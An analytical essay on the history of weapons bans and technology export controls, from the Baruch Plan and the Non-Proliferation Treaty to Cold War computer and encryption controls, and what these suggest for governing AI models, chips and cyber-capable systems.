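In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its scientists warned that the monopoly would last just a few years. That June, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as a negotiator, presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and every other dangerous stage of the work, and inspect the rest. The Security Council's permanent members would have no veto over punishments for violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

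The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have disarmed in return for a promise. The American plan was lopsided too. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls, and even after destroying them it would be the only country whose engineers had ever built one. Trager attributes the failure to the Soviet refusal of strict monitoring and sanctions, which was certainly the immediate cause. But a Soviet leader would have had to accept foreign inspectors and permanent second place in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later.

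While the talks went on, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with anyone, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bomb. The British government decided within months to make its own. American secrecy may have slowed some countries down, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

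#### Denial by two powers

The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been a central and underrated aim of American strategy since 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union. The United States tried to stop friends as well as enemies from getting them, using treaties, arms sales, promises of protection and threats to withdraw that protection. It also considered military attack. Gavin's explanation resembles the reasoning behind Meselson's dollar bomb.

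The Soviet Union had the same reason to worry, particularly about West Germany. For a time, though, rivalry kept the two superpowers from working together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China from getting the bomb, or at least tolerate American action to prevent it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The United States was also promoting a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving West Germany some control over nuclear weapons.

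The United States let the fleet project lapse in the mid-1960s, and agreement soon followed. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons to the five countries that had exploded one before 1967 and forbids them to all others. The treaty openly creates two classes of state, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has the same rule for all its members.

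Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who later helped to propose the AI cartel, describe this arrangement as collusion between the superpowers in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). A superpower that forced an ally to abandon a bomb risked driving it towards the other superpower, much as a shop that raises its prices loses customers unless its competitors raise theirs too. If both superpowers refused to tolerate new nuclear states, the ally could not escape the pressure by switching sides. In 1977, for instance, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, both superpowers and several European governments applied pressure, and South Africa abandoned the test. It later built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990.

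Collusion only partly explains the treaty, because the weaker states also benefited. Members without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. For many governments the greatest benefit was probably that their neighbours joined too. American allies also had the security guarantees described earlier. The drawback is that the bargain spreads nuclear knowledge, and Trager notes that some critics think this led states to pursue weapons they would otherwise have left alone. India, which refused to join a treaty it considered discriminatory, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

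France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

#### Whether the treaty made a difference

Almost every other country belongs to the treaty and has no nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence by itself that the treaty stopped them from building any. Costa Rica, for example, would not have built a bomb without the treaty either. If most of the governments that signed had never wanted nuclear weapons, membership would correlate with restraint even if the treaty did not cause it.

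In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used countries' records of joining other agreements to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments. After adjusting for that willingness, they found that countries that had ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than those that had not.

This is better evidence than a simple count, but it has limits. A government's record on other treaties may not reveal a secret wish for a bomb. Very few countries have tried to build one, so a handful of cases strongly affects the result. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of the powers that enforced it. South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to drop a weapons programme, and that pressure may explain its restraint better than the treaty does. The treaty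 and the pressure were parts of one policy, so a leading power has little reason to separate them, but a similar treaty might restrain countries less without two superpowers to enforce it.

### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s American engineers learned to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The United States first tested the system in 1968 and deployed it in 1970, several years before the Soviet Union could.

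Arms control talks between the superpowers had begun by then, and in 1970 each proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads that suited itself. The Americans had already done much of their testing, so they wanted to prohibit further tests and send inspectors. The Soviets, who had not tested any, wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, without inspectors. Neither side accepted the other's proposal. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

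The American government could accept this because it was ahead. The agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles against 1,054 American ones, but the United States had roughly twice as many warheads in total. A treaty signed on the same day restricted missile defences so tightly that it removed the main reason for putting multiple warheads on a missile, but by then these warheads were in service and the armed forces did not want to give them up.

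The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and began to deploy them about two years later. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more. The biggest, which NATO called the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads, and the Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 of them, with up to 3,080 warheads in total. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos would use 2,108 and leave nearly a thousand. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would have taken 2,108 missiles, more than the whole Soviet land-based force. American officials worried about this calculation for much of the next decade, although it assumed that an untried attack would work almost perfectly and left out the American submarines. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world full of such missiles would be like.

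Multiple warheads helped a strong challenger catch up, but they were not a levelling technology, because only a superpower could afford them. The case still belongs here because the United States may have missed a chance to contain a weapon that later threatened it. The Soviet Union might have refused any ban that left it permanently behind, as it had in 1946. But the chance of a ban was better before the American tests, since satellites could show how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried.

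### Why some attempts worked

The table lists the cases and the leading country in each. For submarines, that country is Britain, although the United States was by then its equal in battleships.

| Case and leading power | Who stood to gain from the weapon | Did the strongest states agree? | Low military value? | Did the leader have a substitute? | What weaker states got from a ban | What happened |
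|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privateering, 1856 (Britain) | United States | Mostly, but not the United States | For most, but not for the United States | Yes, its navy | Protection for neutral trade | Ban held, but navies raided trade instead |
| Submarine, 1922 (Britain) | France, Italy, Japan | No | No | Yes, its surface fleet | Very little | No ban, and later rules failed in war |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (United States) | Soviet Union | No | No | Partly, its air force and industry | Access to atomic energy and eventual American disarmament | Rejected |
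| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (United States) | Dozens of states | Yes, the two superpowers | No | Not needed, since it kept its own weapons | Civilian help, protection, unarmed neighbours | Mostly held, with four exceptions |
| Multiple warheads, 1972 (United States) | Soviet Union | No | No | Yes, single-warhead missiles | Not applicable | No limit, and the challenger caught up |

A table like this makes history look tidier than it is. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and there are five rows, two of which concern the same weapon. With so few cases, almost any explanation will fit if one is flexible about what counts as "low value" or "agreement". The selection is a problem too. Historians study conferences and treaties, so weapons that a leading power simply put up with are easy to overlook. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters Stinger missiles, with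 which one man could shoot down a helicopter. That is about as levelling as a weapon gets, and the leading power handed it out because the helicopters were Soviet. (It later tried to buy the missiles back.)

Even a leading power's motive to act against weapons that threaten its rank is less reliable than Meselson's reasoning suggests. Britain acted on this motive twice, and American nuclear weapons policy has followed it for eighty years. With multiple-warhead missiles, however, the United States focused on its present advantage and gave too little thought to what would happen when that advantage ended. A government is more likely to see a threat to its rank when rivals already have the weapon, or are about to get it, than when it is ahead.

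A leading power may want to restrict a weapon and still fail. Of the conditions in the table, agreement among the strongest states has the most obvious effect on success. Lamberth and Scharre point out that arms control was easier in the Cold War because two governments could settle most of it and other countries could follow. But such agreement is not always enough. All the major naval powers accepted the submarine rules of 1936, yet within five years Germany, Britain and the United States were all breaking them, because following the rules in wartime required captains to risk their ships.

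Low military value also explains a good deal, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it the usual reason for success. It fits privateering for most of the countries that signed in 1856, and it fits biological weapons in 1969. But nuclear weapons are the most valuable weapons of all, and leading powers have contained their spread better than that of any other weapon. Poison gas also fits poorly, because most armies have avoided it even though it is useful. CNAS notes that the mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. The likeliest way to reconcile these cases is that low value makes it easier for a country to give up its *own* weapon, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the superpowers to do.

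A leading power is also more willing to give up a weapon when it has a substitute. The United States could give up its biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and Britain offered to scrap its submarines because it had battleships. The British offer failed because France had too few battleships to rely on instead. The leader's substitute doesn't make other countries more willing to give up the weapon, and it may make them suspicious of the leader's motives.

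Other states need a reason of their own to give up a weapon that threatens a leading power. The Declaration of Paris gave neutral traders such a reason, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave one to non-nuclear states. France was offered nothing comparable in 1922. But the Baruch Plan shows that even a large offer can fail. On paper, it promised the Soviet Union far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has promised anyone, including the end of the American arsenal. The Soviets either did not believe the offer or did not think it was worth accepting inspections.

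The nuclear case is probably the most relevant to AI, since governments value AI too highly to give it up as the United States gave up biological weapons. It is also the least like a biological weapons ban, because the two strongest states, the United States and the Soviet Union, kept their nuclear weapons and worked together to deny them to others. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, both lost influence whenever another country got the bomb. The United States and China are in a different position with AI, because Chinese companies release open-weight models, perhaps with Beijing's encouragement. A similar agreement on AI would require the Chinese government to decide that it loses more than it gains when those models spread.

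## Civilian technologies that leading powers tried to keep to themselves

Leading powers tried to keep spinning machines, computers and encryption from their rivals, even though these technologies had customers all over the world and the companies that made them wanted to sell to them. Governments could restrict submarines and nuclear warheads with less harm to trade, because few businesses wanted them. The restrictions on civilian technologies never stopped rivals for good, but they sometimes caused a delay, which can help the leader a lot if it uses the time well.

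### Britain's workers and machines

From the 1690s Parliament tried to keep British industrial skills at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799. Some punished skilled workers who emigrated and the agents who recruited them, while others banned the export of machinery. In Ireland, anyone who lured a textile worker abroad risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

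The most famous emigrant was Samuel Slater, who spent nearly seven years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago*. The mill spun cotton on Richard Arkwright's water frame, a water-powered machine that took little skill to operate. Slater read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a man for building textile machinery, and in 1789 he sailed for America, having memorized the design. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had a spinning frame. According to City Journal, it worked badly, and the two Scotsmen who had directed its construction had seen Arkwright's system but never run a mill. By the end of 1790 Slater and his partners had opened a working mill, with ten children and one adult supervisor.

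In 1783 someone had got a spinning mule out of Britain to Philadelphia, but nobody there could assemble it. Jeremy concludes that a new machine was at first of little use abroad without a mechanic who understood it. The laws on workers therefore mattered more in those years than the laws on machines, but they were also harder to enforce because an emigrant could lie about his trade. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, told American customs officers that the person who imposes an oath is responsible for it, not the man who takes it for convenience.

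Exporters also smuggled out machines. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), based on Board of Trade records, describes a policy that grew steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about that research, mentions exporters who loaded forbidden machinery at major ports and bought insurance against discovery.

Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, calls the textile laws "largely ineffective". The hand-powered spinning jenny reached the Continent four years after its introduction in Britain, the water frame after ten years and the mule after twenty. It is unclear how much of this delay the laws caused. James Watt's steam engine, which they did not cover, took only about three years. But the mule was difficult to build and run, and France spent half of those twenty years in revolution and war.

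Getting a machine was also easier than competing with British mills. In 1800 the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles running and Britain had 3.3 million. Rosenbloom attributes this gap to Britain's larger scale and its cheaper capital and labour, which let British mills undersell American ones even after paying to ship their goods across the Atlantic. Britain kept an enormous lead in cotton for decades after the technology had leaked, so the laws explain little of its lead.

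#### The end of the bans

Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, although the Board of Trade could license exceptions. By then British engineers disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay, a London pioneer of precision tools, told a parliamentary committee that the French could work from drawings in an encyclopaedia. Manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow replied that even a model was not enough and that a foreigner would need a full-size machine. Jeremy thinks Maudslay overestimated his foreign rivals, at least until they had precision tools like his. Britain later allowed exports of those tools as well.

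In August 1843, William Gladstone, the minister for trade, asked Parliament to repeal the remaining ban on exporting machinery. According to Hansard, he said that smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. When customs officers seized some of the pieces, nobody else wanted them, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them after all.

Gladstone also estimated how much the ban raised foreign manufacturers' costs. They had once paid 50 percent more than British manufacturers for smuggled machines, but could now buy machines of equal quality on the Continent for 20 to 30 percent more. Even if Britain allowed exports, freight and foreign import duties would add 20 to 25 percent to the price, so repeal would save a foreign mill only 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a machine. Since machinery made up about 5 percent of the value of the goods, the saving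 would be 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the price of cloth. By the same arithmetic, the ban had added about 2.5 percent to the cost of foreign cloth when machines could only be smuggled. Gladstone was trying to win a vote, and his figures leave out the time foreign mills lost waiting for smuggled machines. But they suggest that a ban can make a machine much more expensive without much affecting the industry that uses it.

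Meanwhile, British machine makers lost customers because of the ban. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was exceptional. British machine makers told him that Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery after Britain relaxed its controls on exporting it. They also said that Zurich's buyers were ready to order flax machinery, which Britain still controlled, from Leeds, but would go to France and Belgium if they couldn't. The machine makers wanted repeal, so they had reason to exaggerate. But Belgium's machine makers had no reason to help Gladstone's case, and the Belgian minister passed on their complaint that legal British exports were driving them out of the market.

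Charles Hindley, who represented a cotton-spinning town, thought the ban could still work if the government stopped relying on customs officers. He wanted machine makers to submit regular lists of everything they built, because their workmen always knew which orders were for export. Nobody tried his plan, and Parliament repealed the ban that month.

### Computers and machine tools in the Cold War

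The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) early in the Cold War. Its members agreed on lists of goods that they would not sell freely to communist countries, and each government enforced the lists at home. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* points out that no treaty bound the 17 members and that only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after the first sale. A buyer in a neutral country could therefore resell a French or Japanese machine to a communist country.

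*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that CoCom's lists kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect. Each new item meant another sale that some ally could lose and another product that customs officers had to recognise. The Hoover Institution draws a similar lesson from American controls on the Soviet Union, concluding that highly specialised lists can delay a rival's access to particular technologies but doubting that broad ones achieve much.

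The most notorious leak involved Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. They supplied the Soviet Union with $17 million worth of computer-controlled machine tools, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the American diplomats' association. Finding the quieter submarines cost far more than the tools did. A single sale could undo years of restraint by everyone else, because the Soviet navy needed only a few of these machines.

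#### The rising limit on computers

Fast computers were useful for designing weapons as well as for forecasting the weather. The United States measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to sell computers above a set limit to countries such as China and Russia. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, closed in 1994, and the United States kept raising the limit.

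| Date | Limit for China, Russia and similar countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Until 2000 the government set separate limits for military and civilian buyers, and the first two rows of the table show the stricter military limit. In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit almost a thousandfold. GAO had earlier reported that the number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

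The government had to raise the limit somewhat, or office computers would soon have needed licenses. The 2002 limit roughly matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, so each chip contributed nearly 6,000 MTOPS, about three times the 1996 limit for a whole computer. But the limit grew 95-fold in six years, while computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become only 16 times as fast. The government seems to have loosened the controls as well as adjusting them for faster computers.

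The State Department defended the 2002 increase by arguing that buyers could link many weaker computers together. The Defense Department had concluded a few months earlier that such clusters were less capable than a single powerful machine. Officials also justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers at the new limit. GAO asked the companies and found that only one was doing so. Officials had taken the prediction from the computer industry, which feared losing the Chinese market to foreign competitors.

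GAO also noted that countries such as China had found it difficult to build computers this powerful themselves. If so, the old limit was still holding them back when the United States abandoned it. Judging by the rising numbers alone would therefore overstate the evidence that controls on computers must fail. The case better supports the view that the leading country's own exporters make controls hard to keep.

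### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments needed it. When American academics invented methods that businesses could use, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts how the agency tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. The agency also warned an engineers' association that a conference on the subject would break the rules on arms exports. Newspapers accused the NSA of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talking openly with universities, which accepted limited national security reviews of research.

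Encryption products remained munitions under American law, so companies needed permission to export them and could usually sell only weak versions abroad. In the early 1990s those versions generally used a 40-bit key, a string of 40 ones and zeros with 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values. A computer that tested a million values per second would need at most 13 days to try them all. Companies could sell Americans products with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so trying them all would take 2⁸⁸ times as long.

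The government could not control the knowledge in the same way. In 1994 the State Department decided that a printed book of encryption programs could leave the country freely but that a floppy disk containing the same programs was a munition. People abroad could recreate the software by typing the printed code into a computer.

The NSA lost its allies as banks and online shops came to depend on encryption. In 1996 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list that year, and judges began to treat computer code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most customers.

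Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But determined people could still get it, and they were probably the ones the NSA most wanted to overhear. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors not bound by the same rules, and the controls also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States.

Export controls on encryption, which were meant to keep foreign communications readable, also made some American communications easier to attack for more than a decade after the controls ended. Engineers had built the weak "export-grade" option into international standards, and it stayed there after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using it. Vermeer adds that the practice contributed to flaws discovered in 2023 in a radio system that public safety organisations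 use in many countries.

### What a delay is worth

A ban may be worth having even if it eventually fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a rival lacks a technology is worth 10 to the leader, and that controls cost 2 a year and delay the rival by five years. When the rival catches up, the leader has gained 50 and spent 10. Keeping the controls for another twenty years would cost 40 more and cancel the net gain. Britain came close to doing this. Gladstone complained that its ban covered "old and clumsy articles" while missing new and valuable ones. The American limits on computers, by contrast, were updated as the technology changed.

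The strongest case for delay comes from the Cold War. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing before it collapsed in 1991, and a delay that outlasts the rivalry does as much good as permanent prevention. The Soviet military's opponents kept improving their technology, so a stolen computer was often out of date by the time Soviet engineers had copied it. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that the West's stronger economies and better technology made it hard for the Soviet Union to keep pace and helped NATO offset Soviet military advantages. AFSA considers the Soviet campaign against CoCom's export controls perhaps the best indirect evidence that they hurt the Soviet Union.

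It is less clear how much of the Soviet lag the controls caused. AFSA quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that the Soviet system was slow to introduce foreign technology and made poor use even of what it could import or copy. That slowness made each leak less harmful, but it also means the Soviet Union would probably have lagged without CoCom. Lobbying against the controls doesn't show that they caused the lag, because governments also lobby against controls that are merely expensive or humiliating.

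Controls can also speed up the growth of a rival's own industry, as they did in Belgium. In 1962 the United States asked its allies not to supply pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany reluctantly agreed, but Britain, Italy and Japan refused. According to TechCentral, the pipeline opened after only a short delay, and the episode convinced Moscow to become self-sufficient in steel pipes.

The Napoleonic Wars, which disrupted trade between Britain and France, provide better statistical evidence. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* compares regions of the French Empire and finds that those with more protection from British trade built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity and kept that advantage in the long run. Something similar happened in the United States after Congress banned trade with Britain and France in 1807. The price of cloth rose relative to that of raw cotton,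 and investors rushed to build mills. One of them, Francis Cabot Lowell, had studied British looms while living in Scotland. His company's first factory opened in 1815 with 2,000 spindles, as many as the whole country had in 1800.

These mills grew because British cloth had stopped arriving, which left them with customers and no competition. Britain's own ban covered machines, which made it harder to start a mill. Withholding a finished product can therefore protect a rival's manufacturers, while withholding the equipment that makes it can hold them back, at least until someone learns to build the equipment, as the Belgians did.

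The delay was probably worthwhile for narrow military items under CoCom, such as the tools for making propellers. It probably wasn't for British machinery by the 1830s or for encryption by the mid-1990s. By then, serious users could already get the technology elsewhere, and the controls were hurting the leading country's own companies.

### What carries over to AI

A trained AI model resembles encryption software, because anyone who has the file can make a perfect copy. It also takes less expert help to use than the spinning mule sent to Philadelphia did. The file already contains the results of training, and someone who buys a few suitable chips can ask another AI model how to set it up. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, controls on that model can do little to stop its spread, as happened with the ban on exporting encryption code on floppy disks.

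Unpublished models are easier to protect, but their users can still learn from them. Lowell got into British factories and memorised the design of their equipment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion*. Distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers, is comparable, except that a developer can do it from abroad with thousands of accounts. Knowledge of how to train a leading model is more like Slater's, since researchers carry much of it in their heads. Britain was mostly losing skilled workers, though, while American laboratories recruit them from all over the world. If the United States restricted the movement of researchers, it could easily lose more knowledge than it kept.

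Advanced chips are much harder to copy than anything Britain tried to protect. Within five years of the spinning jenny's patent, an immigrant weaver and a local craftsman had each built one in Philadelphia. Chipmaking equipment has thousands of parts, many from specialised suppliers in several countries. In 2023 the Chinese company SMIC surprised analysts by producing an advanced phone chip with older equipment. But according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, the chip was well behind the best Taiwanese ones, and SMIC reportedly had to throw many away. Controls on chipmaking equipment could plausibly delay a rival by years, while controls on AI models seem to gain months.

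The United States now withholds from China both finished chips and the equipment to make them. The chip controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, like the one American mills had after 1807, while the equipment controls make it harder for them to supply that market. The policy therefore depends heavily on the equipment controls, because if they failed, the chip controls might mainly help China's own industry.

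The old dispute over whether a cluster of weak computers can replace a strong one also matters more now. In 2001 one could still argue that it couldn't. Developers now train every leading AI model on thousands of linked chips, so a rival can make up for worse chips by using more of them, although this takes more electricity and the connections between chips become a bottleneck. Limiting each chip's speed is therefore not enough, which may be why the November 2026 rule counts a customer's total computing power.

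The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* attributes part of CoCom's effectiveness to how little the two blocs traded. The United States also lacks this advantage today. China is one of the world's largest trading nations, so smugglers can hide banned chips among millions of legal shipments, and American companies have far more sales to lose there than they ever had in the Soviet Union. However, the most advanced chips depend on so few companies that Washington needs only a handful of governments to cooperate.

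Encryption also suggests that controls can harm the leading country. Companies all over the world use the same software, so if foreign defenders can't use the best AI models to find its flaws, American users remain exposed to those flaws too. Vermeer finds that effective controls have tended to focus on physical things, which favours controlling chips over controlling models. But while chip controls can for years keep a Chinese laboratory from training a model, that delay largely ends once another developer, anywhere in the world, publishes an equally good one.

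## What bioweapons-style control of AI would consist of

The Biological Weapons Convention limits what people may do with a science that almost any country can practise, whereas chip controls limit who can train a powerful model. Governing AI like a biological weapon could mean adopting any of at least five kinds of rule.

| Form of control | Who must agree | What it forbids | What outsiders could check | Effect on the leading power |
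|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renunciation | Only the leading power | Its own work on a capability | Very little | Loses the capability, whatever rivals do |
| Purpose-based prohibition | The United States and China, preferably most states | Named hostile uses | Attacks, once they have happened | Small, since it keeps the technology |
| Limits on users | Every country whose companies have the capability | Supplying it to unapproved users | Published models, and customer records if companies open them | Gains, since it keeps the capability and helps choose who else gets it |
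| Ban on a class of systems | The United States, China and the countries that supply advanced chips | Training models above a set size | Large data centres and sales of chips | Gives up most, since it is nearest the limit |
| Incident reporting | Countries with AI developers, preferably all states | Keeping quiet about serious incidents | Whether victims tell the same story | Small, apart from embarrassment |

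Suppose an American company trains a model that can find flaws in a hospital's network and write both a repair for each flaw and a program that exploits it. The hospital's security staff would want this model, and so would a ransomware gang and an intelligence agency.

### Telling peaceful uses from hostile ones

Governments have often tried to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, studies such efforts for 24 technologies, from machine guns to satellites, and finds that the prospects for an agreement depend heavily on two conditions.

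One condition is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has armour and large guns. Other technologies look the same in both uses, come from the same factories, or can be converted quickly. The hacking model is an extreme case, because the same file can be used to protect a hospital or attack it, and switching between the two takes only one new instruction.

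Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space rockets. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

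The other condition is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection risky, because inspectors learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspectors might have settled what each spacecraft was for. But American forces and many businesses relied on satellites by then, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors gained could create "an unacceptable risk".

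The hacking model would cause the same conflict between proof and secrecy. To prove to China that they were not using it against Chinese power stations, American spies would have to show which networks they had searched and which flaws they had found. A flaw is useful to a spy only while the network's owner doesn't know about it, so this disclosure would make all the flaws useless. Inspectors who examined the model might copy it or learn how to get round the safeguards on the company's other products.

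Nuclear inspections avoid most of this trouble because nuclear technology has so few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside and measure. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but those secrets concerned reactors and would have revealed little about German tanks or aircraft. The inspections also reassured the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

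The table gives Vaynman and Volpe's ratings for the technologies closest to this comparison. The entry for AI is a forecast.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Military use | Civilian use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | With difficulty | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with inspections |
| Chemical | With difficulty | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | With difficulty | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
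| Cyberweapons | With difficulty | Wide | Wide | Governments considered limits but agreed on none |
| AI | With difficulty | Wide | Wide | No agreement expected |

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that the obstacles to controlling AI are "insurmountable". They give chemical and biological technology identical ratings, yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so something else must have made the difference. The attitudes of the two industries and American politics in 2001 are likely explanations. They also find only five technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Of these, biology did get a treaty, and governments have had little reason to limit motor vehicles, so only cyberweapons, drones and space weapons are real failures of arms control. The prospects for controlling AI would also improve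 if its military uses became easier to distinguish from civilian ones, as happened with missiles. One way to try this would be the separate military hardware that Vaynman and Volpe later suggested for their AI cartel.

In the RAND study that covers encryption, Vermeer also compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He leaves out chemical weapons and separates biological weapons from genetic engineering, because an international norm already forbids them. He thinks the right model depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, how much it costs to build, and whether it needs physical resources that someone can monitor.

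If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on such things, Vermeer thinks an agency like the one that does nuclear inspections might work. That agency should share the benefits of AI, so that other countries have less reason to build their own. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most of the rules to engineers and companies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers to follow genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on norms with the help of bodies they trusted. He warns against repeating the controls on encryption.

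The hacking model would fit two of these descriptions within a year. It would be dangerous, expensive and dependent on a few large data centres while only its developer had it, then dangerous and cheap once somebody released an equally good open-weight model. That took about five months for Claude Mythos Preview, so a nuclear-style agency would have very little time to control each new capability.

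### Renunciation

If the United States followed the example of Nixon's 1969 order on biological weapons, it would stop American companies and agencies from building models that can attack networks. It could do this without anyone's consent, but others could not easily check that it had complied. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive weapons where defence required it. In network security, that exception would cover almost everything, because the usual way to test a network's defences, such as a hospital's, is to attack them.

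A developer could try to remove only a model's ability to attack, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at breaking into networks after Moonshot tried this. A more thorough attempt would probably make the model worse at defence too. American hospitals would then have to defend their networks without it, while foreign attackers used whatever models their own countries produced.

If one country restrained itself, its rivals would probably not follow. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that countries mostly kept the laws of war when their enemies did. "Unilateral restraint is rare," Morrow concluded. War is a severe test of restraint, so governments may be more willing to show it in peacetime.

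Scientists have temporarily renounced research before. In the mid-1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for starting again. Vermeer credits this success to a small community with a narrow, technical worry, but notes that even many signatories of the 2023 call for a pause in AI ignored it.

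Asilomar offers little reassurance about rival governments, though. While Soviet scientists were in California helping to agree on how to do research safely, their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat.

### A ban on hostile uses

A purpose-based prohibition would leave the hacking model legal but forbid certain uses of it, such as shutting down a hospital or cutting off a city's electricity in peacetime. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids every hostile purpose. Governments are unlikely to accept that for AI, because their armed forces already use it to analyse intelligence and recommend targets. They would instead have to list the uses they wanted to ban.

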